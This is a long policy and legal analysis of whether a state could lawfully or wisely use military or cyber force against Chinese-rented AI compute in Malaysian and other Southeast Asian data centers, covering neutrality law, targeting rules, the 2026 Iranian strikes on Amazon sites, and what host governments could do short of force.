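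An attacker that feared a sudden breakthrough would be the least willing to leave the offshore chips running. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what makes states more likely to attack. A RAND paper with nearly the same title, quoted in the AI research newsletter Import AI, concluded that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AI to bring decisive military advantages, especially if change is rapid and the first state to benefit keeps its lead. Leaders with those beliefs might well consider 40 percent of China's frontier-usable compute too much to leave running. They would then face pressure to extend the attack to other countries. Leaders who expected slower change could wait for leases to end, but they would have less reason to attack at all.

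### Would a secret project be abroad?

A secret Chinese military project would probably not be in Johor, because too many foreign operators, suppliers and lenders can learn who the tenants are. China would presumably also guard military data at least as closely as the private data it bars companies from sending abroad.

Secrecy would be much easier to maintain inside China than abroad. According to AI Frontiers, leading Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate than Western ones, partly because the Chinese state has more freedom to monitor its own people. AI Frontiers also cites the legal requirement that Chinese firms assist the government. Wildeford and Delaney think a sufficiently motivated military could use underground or otherwise hardened data centers if the project needed physical protection. Those would have to be on territory the military controlled.

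Domestic projects would have to use worse chips or smuggled ones, but China's military could still benefit from offshore training. A commercial developer could train a general model in Malaysia, copy the weights to China and adapt the model there for military use. The offshore cluster would matter most to a worried rival before the weights were copied, when it would show no sign of military use.

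If the most important work is in China, the national share of 40 percent overstates how much compute that work would keep after a strike. A project whose chips are all in China would keep only 10 percent of them if *d* were 0.9. A commercial developer with 80 percent of its compute abroad would keep 82 percent after the same attack. A strike confined to China could therefore severely damage the program that worried the attacker while doing much less harm to commercial companies such as Moonshot.

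After a strike, the Chinese government might take over the surviving domestic chips for its secret military project and move commercial work to Johor, or it might restart the project on rented servers abroad. Restarting it abroad would expose the project to foreign operators when every Chinese tenant would be under suspicion. Moving commercial customers would be less risky, so the offshore data centers might help the project most by running commercial work and freeing domestic chips.

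The rival might instead fear a commercial laboratory, which would be reasonable if the most capable Chinese models came from companies that train abroad. Ending those companies' rentals of computing power abroad could then stop more of the work than a strike on China, and the rival would have less to gain from using force.

### The danger of attacking a nuclear-armed state

The offshore share affects how much compute would survive a strike, but attacking China would be no safer because the share doesn't change how Beijing might respond. Between two-thirds and four-fifths of the compute would still be on the territory of a nuclear-armed state, and an attacker would have to destroy most of it to achieve the larger reductions in the table.

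Even a cyberattack might provoke nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's policy could be different, but the American example shows why a government can't assume that a cyberattack would stay limited. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economic and military power, so the victim might see the attack as much broader than the attacker intended.

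Misunderstanding is another danger. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a standoff like MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that there may always be somebody who "doesn't get the word". With offshore compute, operators and host governments would also have to understand what was happening. If a Malaysian operator kept a Chinese cluster running while its lawyers read an American order, Washington might take the delay as a refusal. If the operator shut the cluster down quickly, Beijing might take that as proof that Malaysia had helped plan the attack.

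An incomplete strike could increase the danger. If the attacker believed that the remaining 28 or 40 percent was enough for China to succeed, it would have a reason to attack again, and China would have a reason to use the surviving compute quickly or retaliate before losing it. Also ending the rentals would lower the remainder to 10 percent in the model, but the attacker would still have carried out a large attack on China.

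## Would force against a data center in a neutral country be lawful?

Bombing a commercial data center in Malaysia because Chinese firms train AI models there would almost certainly be unlawful in peacetime, and probably also in a war between the United States and China. The main exception would be a data center that the Chinese military was using for its operations, if Malaysia had failed to end that use and the attacker had no other way to end it in time.

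The UN Charter and the law of neutrality govern whether an attacker may use force on the host country's territory, and the law of armed conflict governs which buildings it may hit. An attack must satisfy all three, so a data center could be a lawful military target and still be unlawful to attack because of the country it is in.

### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. A missile strike on a data center in Johor would be a use of force against Malaysia, even if the attacker's dispute was with China and a private company owned the building.

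The UN Charter's ban on threats of force complicates Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the deterrence scheme that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, treated a threat as unlawful whenever the threatened force would be. A government could therefore violate the Charter by publicly threatening to destroy Chinese-rented clusters in Malaysia, even if it never attacked them.

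The attacker would need Malaysia's consent, authorization from the UN Security Council, or a valid claim of self-defense to act lawfully. A Malaysian government willing to consent could order the servers switched off itself, so there would be little reason for a strike. China could veto authorization by the Security Council. That leaves self-defense, which Article 51 of the UN Charter allows "if an armed attack occurs".

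### Is training a model an armed attack?

Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, because it only involves running calculations. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. Al Jazeera's *Iran’s legal case for striking the Gulf collapses under scrutiny* applies this distinction to American bases in the Gulf and concludes that their mere presence was not an armed attack on Iran. A rented server running a commercial training job is much further from that threshold than a foreign military base is.

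Many governments accept that a state can sometimes use force in self-defense before an attack happens. They usually trace the standard to the dispute over the Caroline, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed into New York and destroyed it, although Britain and the United States were at peace. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

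A training run would rarely meet that standard. It can last for months, and the attacker could ask the operator or the host government to stop it.

The American and British governments use a looser test, in which they also consider how severe the expected attack would be and whether there would be a later chance to prevent it. A supporter of a strike could argue that superintelligence would give China an overwhelming advantage as soon as training finished, so the training run would be the last chance to act. This is probably the best case for self-defense, but it still lacks evidence that China intends to attack anyone, since a finished model would only be evidence of greater capability.

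Other governments have not usually accepted a dangerous capability as enough to justify force. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor. *Gulf States and Iran* (Redaelli and Bultrini, 2026) reports that international legal opinion has also strongly rejected the American argument for anticipatory self-defense against Iran's nuclear program. Uranium enrichment has a much clearer connection to a weapon than training a general-purpose AI model.

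### "Unwilling or unable"

A valid claim of self-defense against China would not automatically permit force in Malaysia, which would not have attacked anyone. In such cases, some governments rely on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which holds that the victim of an armed attack may use force on another state's territory if that state won't or can't stop the threat there. The United States used this argument to justify bombing the Islamic State in Syria from 2014. The United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Israel, Turkey and Russia have also endorsed the doctrine or something close to it.

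Mexico and Brazil have objected. Critics also cite the ICJ's 2005 judgment on Uganda's military operations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court rejected Uganda's claim of self-defense because it could not attribute the rebel attacks on Uganda to the Congolese state.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 states. Its summit declarations describe Article 51 as restrictive and oppose any reinterpretation. That position is hard to reconcile with the doctrine, though the declarations don't reject it by name. None of the four countries is usually counted among the doctrine's supporters. The United States and China have both joined these countries in Southeast Asia's Treaty of Amity and Cooperation, whose parties renounce the threat or use of force against one another.

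Even a government that accepts the doctrine would have difficulty applying it here. Malaysia controls Johor and could close a data center there. An attacker might cite the Malaysian minister's admission that his government didn't know who was importing AI chips, but the attacker could remedy that by telling Malaysia what it knew. If Malaysia then refused to act, the attacker would still have to show that Malaysia was failing to stop an armed attack and not just a commercial training run.

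Israel's strike on Doha in September 2025 was much easier to justify than a strike on Johor would be. Israel was already fighting Hamas, and it bombed a building where it believed the group's leaders were meeting. Two days later, all 15 members of the Security Council, including the United States, condemned the strike and backed Qatar's sovereignty in a statement that did not name Israel. The statement was not a legal ruling, but it suggests that few governments think a country gives up the protection of its borders by hosting one side's leaders.

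### What a neutral host has to prevent

A disabling strike on China would itself start an international armed conflict, and the law of neutrality would apply from then on. The main treaty is the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907), usually called Hague Convention V. These are the articles that matter most for a data center:

- Article 1 makes neutral territory inviolable.
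- Articles 2 to 5 forbid belligerents, the states at war, to move troops or military supplies across neutral territory or to set up military communications stations there. The neutral state must not allow either.
- Under Article 7, a neutral state does not have to stop exports of arms or of anything else useful to an army.
- Under Article 8, it does not have to stop belligerents from using telegraph or telephone cables, whether the state or a private company owns them.
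- Under Article 9, if it does restrict exports or cables, it must apply the restriction equally to both sides.

By its own terms, the convention applies only between states that have joined it, and only if all the belligerents have joined. This limit may matter less than it appears to. Kudrin (2026) notes in *The U.S.-Iran War* that the Gulf states never joined, but that many scholars consider the law of neutrality binding on all states as customary law.

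Nobody in 1907 had to classify rented computing power. The table compares it with the activities that the convention does cover.

| If rented computing is like | Why it fits | Why it doesn't | What the host would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cable | A belligerent's data passes through private equipment open to paying customers | A cable only carries messages, while a data center produces something new | Nothing, as long as it treats both sides alike |
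| A supply of arms or goods | A private company provides something useful and the product, the model weights, goes to China | The chips stay where they are, and the operator provides a service | Nothing, as long as it treats both sides alike |
| A military base or station | Chinese forces could run operations from the servers | Commercial clusters serve companies and the public | Stop the use |

Ordinary rentals to firms such as Alibaba or ByteDance are most like private supply. Article 18 supports this reading because it doesn't treat neutral persons as taking a belligerent's side when they sell it supplies or lend it money. If Chinese forces had servers in Johor for their exclusive use and directed military operations from them, the comparison with a base would be much stronger. Article 3 covers a belligerent's prewar communications installations if it uses them for "purely military purposes"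 and has not opened them to the public.

Whether rented computing counts as a cable or a supply matters in wartime. Article 9 requires a neutral government to make private cable companies treat both sides alike, but it does not extend this duty to companies that sell goods. A Malaysian operator could therefore drop its Chinese customers and keep its American ones if rented computing counts as a supply, but Malaysia might have to prevent that if it counts as a cable. Under either reading, a wartime order from the Malaysian government to cut off only Chinese firms would be hard to reconcile with Article 9. Completing the cut-off before the war started would avoid most of this problem.

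In older wars, neutral companies could sell to either side, but belligerents could seize war supplies at sea on their way to the enemy. Model weights sent over a network can't be seized this way, so an attacker could fairly complain that the rules are no longer balanced. That is a reason to update the law, but it does not make an attack on Malaysian territory lawful in the meantime.

During the Spanish-American War of 1898, the US Navy cut a British company's telegraph cables to disrupt Spanish military communications. An arbitration tribunal decided in 1923 that the company was owed nothing. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) concludes that cloud companies would have little chance of compensation today. But the cables cut in 1898 served Cuba, which Spain then ruled. The case therefore suggests that a Malaysian company could lose a data center in Shanghai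 without compensation, but not that the attacker could destroy the same company's building in Johor, Malaysia.

### When the neutral state fails to act

If a belligerent misuses neutral territory and the neutral state doesn't stop it, the other side has a limited right to act. Kudrin quotes a manual on air and missile warfare, written by experts at Harvard, that allows force only if the violation of neutrality is serious and there is no "feasible and timely alternative". The force must be no more than is necessary to end the violation. Because the right depends on an enemy violation, it would not cover a Malaysian company that was lawfully renting servers to a Chinese one.

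The United States made a similar argument when it sent troops into Cambodia in 1970. North Vietnam had tens of thousands of soldiers there, who crossed the border to fight in South Vietnam, and American officials said that Cambodia was unable to stop them. Many governments and lawyers still rejected the argument. The facts supporting it would be far weaker in Johor, where the Chinese presence consists of customers who use the data centers remotely.

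It is also unclear how much of this right remains. Article 103 gives the Charter priority over other treaties, and according to the British military's legal manual, which Kudrin cites, the Charter has largely superseded the traditional law of neutrality. On that view, the attacker would still need a claim of self-defense.

A host might also help one side without fighting for it. Lawyers call this non-belligerency, and Redaelli and Bultrini cite Italy and Germany, which let American forces use their bases and airspace during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Singapore, which gives American forces access to its military facilities, might be in this position in a war between the United States and China. Redaelli and Bultrini argue that a host that knowingly helps another state commit aggression is legally responsible for that help. The victim may demand compensation or suspend its obligations to the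 host, but it may not respond with force.

The answer changes if the host lets a belligerent launch attacks from its territory, which is itself aggression under the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition. Opinio Juris' *Gulf States and Iran* (2026), the second part of the same analysis, finds strikes on the installations used for those attacks easier to justify than strikes on the host's other infrastructure. A cluster in Johor might come under this rule if Chinese forces were using it to conduct destructive cyberattacks with Malaysia's knowledge and permission, but it would not if it were training a chatbot.

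### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Iran's attacks on Amazon in 2026 were the first publicly confirmed military strikes on a major commercial cloud provider. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, and on 1 March Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon confirmed in a statement, quoted in The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*, that the two sites "were directly struck" and that a drone strike close to a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged it. Fortune (2026) and Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported the same. It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain site.

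Banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service lost access to their systems. Amazon's data centers in both countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Some of Iran's other claims are weaker. It claimed to have targeted Microsoft's facilities too, but Microsoft denied they were hit. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) relays a July claim by Iran's Revolutionary Guards about cruise missiles.

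Iranian state media called the data centers legitimate targets because the American military used AI systems hosted by Amazon, including Anthropic's Claude. There is no public evidence that the sites Iran hit were running these systems for the military. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that the Pentagon generally requires cloud contractors to store its data in the United States or on military premises, although officials can authorize exceptions.

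Lawyers disagreed about how much they could conclude from these facts. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, called the Iranian strikes likely war crimes and argued that the law generally prohibits attacks on data centers. They had too little information to judge the reported American and Israeli strikes on two data centers in Tehran. According to the Just Security analysis, the Iranian strikes were unlawful if the sites had no current or planned military use, but there was too little public information for a definitive judgment. Iranian television reported that the attacks were meant "to identify the role" of the data centers in military activities. The analysis criticized this rationale because an attacker has to establish that role before attacking.

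That legal debate left open whether Iran could lawfully attack the Emirates and Bahrain at all. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2817 (2026)* addressed that question on 11 March. It condemned Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan as a breach of international law and affirmed the victims' right of self-defense. The vote was 13 to 0, with China and Russia abstaining, according to Stein (2026). The resolution deplored attacks on critical civilian infrastructure but didn't mention data centers.

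The United States voted for the Council's resolution condemning Iran's attacks on the Gulf states, which would make an American strike on Malaysia harder to defend. The Council condemned those attacks even though the Gulf states hosted large American bases while American forces were bombing Iran, whereas Malaysia has no Chinese bases. A strike would also legally put the attacker in an armed conflict with Malaysia. Just Security reached the same conclusion about Iran's attacks on the Emirates and Bahrain.

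### When a data center is a military objective

If an attacker somehow had the right to use force in Malaysia, it would still have to show that the data center was a military objective. The accepted definition is in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol but uses the same definition. An object qualifies only if:

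- its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and
- destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

For a data center, the important words are "use", meaning what it is doing now, and "purpose", meaning its intended future use. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains that an attacker relying on future use needs reliable evidence that the enemy will use the object that way, not just that it could. The table applies this to hypothetical cases in Johor, leaving aside Malaysia's neutrality.

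| What the data center is doing | Is it a military objective? |
|---|---|
| Running targeting software for Chinese forces | Yes |
| Training or updating a model that Chinese forces are using in the war | Probably |
| Training a commercial model that the military might adapt later | Probably not, without evidence of a plan to do so |
| Earning money for a Chinese company | No, in the view of most states; possibly, in the American view |
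| Serving customers, after training a model that Chinese forces now use | No |

The second row follows the view of Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer who told The Intercept (2026) that a facility could become a target if it was currently training a model used in military operations. He and Just Security agree that past training does not make a facility a target. A data center in Johor could therefore lose its military status on the day the tenant finished the model and copied the weights to China, even though the weights would then be more useful to the Chinese military.

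The row on revenue reflects a long-running dispute. The United States counts objects that help the enemy sustain a war, such as oil exports that pay for it, as possible military objectives. Most other states and commentators think the connection to the fighting is too remote. American officials might want to apply their broader test to frontier AI because of its importance to China's economy, but few others would agree.

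An attacker also has to resolve doubts about what a building is for. Under the Pentagon's manual, commanders are to presume an object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. This presumption would be a serious obstacle in Johor, where outsiders seldom have recent proof of who is using the chips or for what.

### The other tenants

If a data center has several buildings, each needs its own assessment, so a military tenant in one would not make the whole campus a target. But under the majority view, any effective military use of a building can make the entire building a military objective.

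Even then, the rule of proportionality makes the attack unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose a building holds 20,000 AI chips, of which the Chinese military uses 5,000, while a hospital group and several banks use the rest. The United States and Israel would treat the building as one target and not count the loss of the other 15,000 chips as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count that loss and require feasible steps to spare those chips. All three would count deaths among staff and damage to neighboring buildings.

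Lost services are harder to weigh. If patients foreseeably died because the attack cut hospitals off from their records, those deaths would count under either view. A week without banking apps in Malaysia generally would not. Just Security notes that attackers often can't foresee these effects because they seldom know what services a data center provides.

In the proportionality calculation, the military advantage of a strike depends on what the enemy can replace. Destroying one of several copies of the same data achieves little, while destroying thousands of scarce AI chips that run or update military systems could achieve much more. The legal case for striking a military AI cluster is therefore stronger than for striking an archive, but only while there is evidence that the cluster does military work.

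Moffet and Travers are stricter, doubting that a bomb or missile could hit military servers without also destroying civilian ones in the same building, and consider such an attack likely to be indiscriminate. They also want governments to keep military computing physically separate from civilian computing, which the duty to protect civilians from the effects of attacks requires where feasible. If the Chinese military rented space in a Johor building shared with civilian tenants, China might be breaching that duty, but the attacker would still owe those tenants the same care.

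### Cyber operations

A cyber operation against the same data center could be easier to justify under the rules on targeting, because it might disable particular servers without damaging the building or disrupting other tenants. Just Security suggests that, on the Red Cross's view, an attacker might have to use a cyber operation if it was feasible. But that duty concerns how to carry out an otherwise lawful attack, so it gives the attacker no right to enter computers in Malaysia.

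The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by a group of experts, provides the most detailed guidance and is influential but not binding. The experts assess a peacetime cyber operation by comparing its scale and effects with those of physical force. An operation that destroyed thousands of chips would probably count as a use of force and need the same justification as a bombing, but locking a tenant out of its account for a few days probably would not count as force.

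An operation below that level could still violate Malaysia's sovereignty. France takes a broad view of sovereignty in cyberspace, while the British government doubts that it is a separate rule there. A state may sometimes break an obligation in response to another state's earlier breach, but only against the state responsible, and Malaysia does not commit a breach by letting companies rent out computers. The manual also covers the duty of due diligence, which National Security Archive (2019) summarizes as a state's duty to keep others from misusing its territory. An attacker could invoke that duty if Chinese hackers were working from Malaysian servers, but would have much more trouble invoking it against the training of a commercial model.

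The Tallinn Manual treats computer systems in neutral territory as protected in wartime, whoever owns them, so servers that a Chinese subsidiary bought and installed in Johor would be covered as well as rented ones. According to CCDCOE, the cyber defense center in Estonia that hosted the project, the manual prohibits exercising belligerent rights by cyber means in neutral territory. A belligerent that wiped the servers in Johor would violate Malaysia's neutrality even if nobody was hurt and no other tenant noticed.

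The experts were more flexible about side effects in neutral countries. If a lawful operation against networks inside China left customers unable to reach their servers in Malaysia, the operation itself would take place on enemy territory and only its effects would reach Malaysia. Foreseeable side effects can still breach neutrality, and the experts favored judging each case separately, but they thought states were unlikely to let minor effects rule out an otherwise legitimate attack. They set no threshold for minor effects, so it is unclear how much lost business in Johor would count as minor.

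## What would host governments do, and what would action on their soil cost?

The four main host states would probably help the United States cut off Chinese customers if Washington presented the request as enforcement of a trade rule. They would be much less willing to help with a military campaign against China, and none seems likely to consent to an attack on its own territory. By early December 2026, all four governments had offered some cooperation with the remote access rule. Their statements dealt with licenses and smuggling, so any account of what they would do in a war is a forecast.

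Hosts outside Southeast Asia matter less. The Institute for Progress forecast in October that the region would hold about 75 percent of China's overseas AI compute by the end of 2026, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* (2026). Some of the rest is in American treaty allies such as Japan and Norway.

### Malaysia

Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on 25 November 2026 that Malaysia "will comply" with foreign chip rules. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that he expected the trade ministry and Washington to find common ground in talks. A week earlier, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had asked the United States to clarify what the rule meant for data center services to third parties. He promised to inform every approved data center project once Washington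 officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

Malaysia can respond quickly when the United States names specific companies. On 24 November, shortly after the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies, Malaysia's trade ministry announced a notice to every data center operator in the country. The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* reports that the notice would advise operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The notice was only advisory, and it covered Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary but not Alibaba itself, ByteDance or Tencent.

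Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025 covers moving chips out of the country or through it, so it gives the government little power over rentals. According to Asia Financial's *China May be Hit by Malaysia's Move to Slow Data Centre Growth*, Chinese data centers could still import American chips and use them in Malaysia. Malaysia introduced the rule while facing a 25 percent American tariff, and an analyst quoted in Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* thought the ministry was trying to avoid becoming a target of chip controls itself.

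Johari acknowledged a similar gap on 12 November 2026, when reporters asked about investigating Speedmatrix. If companies buy chips for their own use in Malaysian data centers, he said, "then I cannot see what law that we need to use" (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). A day later, the ministry began checking whether Speedmatrix's chips had left the country, a matter that existing law does cover.

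A trade agreement with Malaysia could have given Washington a firmer basis for its requests, because the agreement's security provisions call for cooperation on export controls. The two governments signed it in October 2025, but Malaysia has not ratified it. After the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind the deal in February 2026, Johari called it "null and void". The Nation's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026) reports that Malaysia was still waiting for Washington's next move, so the agreement's legal status remained unclear.

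Five opposition MPs also sued the prime minister and the government over the agreement. The government asked the court to throw out the case in June, according to The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026). In July, Johari was still promising to consult MPs before deciding on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). A government being sued over a tariff deal would probably suffer serious political damage if it helped with an attack on China.

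### Singapore

A Singaporean minister said in CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties to bypass US* that the country has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. In practice, it cooperates closely. On 17 November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the government could facilitate American checks on companies there, as it had in June 2025, when BIS inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed. He also said of the chips installed in Singapore, "We know exactly how they are deployed", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. If he is right, Singapore could identify a tenant much faster than Malaysia, whose trade ministry lacks data on operators' Chinese customers.

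Singapore has also used its own fraud law against people suspected of getting around American controls. Prosecutors allege that executives of the Aperia Group, a Singaporean cloud business, falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that police seized about S$1 million and barred the sale of a S$55 million bungalow. By November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and four companies, according to The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*.

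The fraud case also shows the limits of this approach. Police made the first charges public in early 2025, but in July 2026 the case was still in pre-trial hearings, with Aperia's former chief executive and three companies contesting every charge, according to The Straits Times. The alleged crime is lying to suppliers, which an operator that openly rented servers to Alibaba would not have done.

American forces use Singapore's air and naval bases under a 1990 memorandum, renewed in 2019 until 2035. Singapore isn't a treaty ally, and the memorandum doesn't oblige it to join an American war. But Singapore could withhold access to the bases, which is one reason an unapproved attack there would be a strange choice for Washington.

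### Indonesia and Thailand

Indonesia calls its foreign policy "free and active" and belongs to no military alliance. Its government was reviewing the remote access rule in November and was open to "technical dialogue" about it, according to The Standard's *Singapore seeks 'trusted access' to AI chips after US curbs*.

*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026), a Straits Times report, cites a senior official who said Indonesian police searched the subsidiary's office earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request. They found no AI chips, only server racks that appeared never to have left their packaging. The official was anonymous and the police declined to comment. If the account is accurate, non-alignment does not stop Indonesia from quietly inspecting a site for the United States when it can treat the matter as an ordinary criminal inquiry. It would have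 much more trouble explaining a public role in an attack on China.

Thailand is a US treaty ally under the Manila Pact of 1954, which remained in force after SEATO, the regional organization built on it, disbanded. Each party agreed to act against an armed attack on another, although the United States limited its own commitment to communist aggression and promised only to consult in other cases. The pact doesn't require Thailand to disconnect any servers. An American strike there would hit a country that the United States has promised to help defend.

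Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her government would scrutinize data centers that import high-end chips and act against any that re-export them. She also worried that new projects might be unable to finish construction without American approval, and said Thailand would have to talk to Washington "to make sure that the chips are coming".

### The Five Power Defence Arrangements

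The Five Power Defence Arrangements, in place since 1971, link Malaysia and Singapore to Britain, Australia and New Zealand. If Malaysia or Singapore faces an armed attack from outside, or the threat of one, the five governments must consult immediately and decide what to do, jointly or separately, but none is obliged to fight. Indonesia and Thailand are not members.

Even this weak obligation would embarrass the United States if it struck Johor. Malaysia could ask Britain, Australia and New Zealand, which are among Washington's closest intelligence partners, to discuss measures against the United States. They would almost certainly not use force. But Britain and Australia might stop sharing intelligence for the campaign or refuse the use of their bases, and either would hurt more than a diplomatic protest. A secret cyber operation might not trigger consultations, because the governments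 could disagree about whether it was an armed attack.

### What a host could order

A host government can stop a Chinese tenant in several ways without letting anyone use force. The times in the table are rough judgments and assume that the government wants to act.

| Step | Domestic legal power | Likely time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the site | Malaysia: Strategic Trade Act 2010, if it suspects illegal exports. Singapore: customs and fraud investigations. Indonesia: police search | Days to weeks | Finds chips more easily than remote users |
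| Order the operator to disconnect a tenant | No clear everyday power in any of the four; perhaps emergency powers | Days with a willing operator or emergency powers; a year or more if it needs a new law | Lawsuits and claims for compensation |
| Cut the electricity | Influence over utilities; no specific power for this purpose | Hours to days after a decision | Hits every tenant in the building |
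| Seize the servers | Criminal investigation | Days to weeks for a first order; years for a final judgment | Needs evidence of a crime |
| Refuse | None needed | Immediate | Puts future American chips at risk |

Disconnecting a tenant would achieve what the United States wants with the least damage, but it has the weakest legal basis. Malaysia's best legal basis for it may be the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which lets the government suspend licenses and take temporary possession of network facilities in a public emergency. The act was written for telecommunications, and it is uncertain whether a court would apply it to rented AI servers.

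New licensing laws could fill the gap. Malaysia expects to bring its data center bill to parliament in 2027. Singapore's government introduced a bill in September 2026 that would require large data centers and cloud companies to have licenses by mid-2027. Companies could be fined up to S$1 million or 10 percent of local turnover for failures of security, continuity and incident reporting, according to The Straits Times' *Data centre operators seek adequate time to meet green targets*. Serving a Chinese customer would not be an offense. A draft law in Thailand would also require a license from the digital economy minister, according to National Law Review's *Implementation of New Regulatory Regime for Data Centers* (2026). A government that licenses operators can attach conditions, which could include suspending a named customer on request.

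Thailand already has strong control over new data center projects through their electricity supply. The Nation's *Thailand tightens data centre rules as AI demand grows* (2026) reports that large investors must provide a bank guarantee of 4.5 million baht for each megawatt they reserve, and that officials screen projects for their power supply. Control over electricity is less useful against a data center that is already running, because cutting its power would also stop service to every other customer in the building once the backup generators ran out of fuel.

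Most governments would probably start by phoning the operator with informal advice. An operator that wants land, electricity and permits for its next building has good reason to follow that advice. Malaysia's notice of 24 November relied on that kind of influence. Informal advice would be least effective with an operator that had no plans to expand, or that earned most of its income from one Chinese customer.

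### Pressure from both sides

The United States has more leverage over Malaysia than China does in peacetime. Johari put Malaysia's 2025 trade with the United States at 367 billion ringgit, including 233 billion in Malaysian exports, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt assessing developments after Trump’s tariffs struck down* (2026). The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that American companies were the largest foreign investors in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with about 38 billion each from China and Singapore. Some investment recorded as Singaporean may come from companies with Chinese owners or customers, so the American lead over China could be smaller than it looks.

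Malaysia could afford to lose its Chinese data center customers. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the American rule would lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, in which it disrupted data centers for six months and postponed a quarter of the capacity under construction. That would be a small loss for an economy that grew by 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but a heavy one for Johor and the operators concerned. Demand from big American cloud companies would soften the loss, since they are already the main data center clients of several Malaysian builders, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026).

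Singapore depends on American business even more visibly. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said about 6,000 US companies operate there, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. On 1 December, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised Singapore's cooperation and promised that "trustworthy entities" would keep getting American technology, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. His promise implies that other companies might lose access. Chen warns in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone on chips, even when that hurts its partners.

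China has so far aimed its threats at Washington. On 17 November, its commerce ministry promised "countermeasures" if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* thought China might tighten its export controls on critical minerals. Tighter controls could hurt electronics factories in Malaysia and Thailand even if China meant to hurt only American companies.

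China could also punish operators directly. In May 2025, after BIS warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend chips, China's commerce ministry said that any organization or individual helping to implement the American measures could be breaking Chinese law. Shine reported the warning in *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*. China could apply the same reasoning to a data center company that disconnected Alibaba. This threat would matter most to companies with staff, suppliers or other customers in China. China's foreign ministry has already called the remote access rule "long-arm jurisdiction" that interferes in China's trade with other countries, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

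Hosts are likely to side with Washington as long as this remains a trade dispute, because China cannot supply comparable chips. War would change their incentives. A host might shut down the Chinese clusters to keep the conflict off its territory, or leave them running because closing them would look like joining the attack. American officials would be unwise to assume that the promises of November 2026 would still hold after a strike on Shanghai.

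### The cost of acting without consent

No published study seems to estimate how many people a strike on a Southeast Asian data center would kill. The buildings need few staff for their size, so a night attack on an isolated site might kill very few. An attack on a site under construction could kill more, because large crews may be working there. Fewer than half of Malaysia's approved projects were operating in November 2026, and some of the others were still being built. Any mistake in Johor would also happen close to Singapore.

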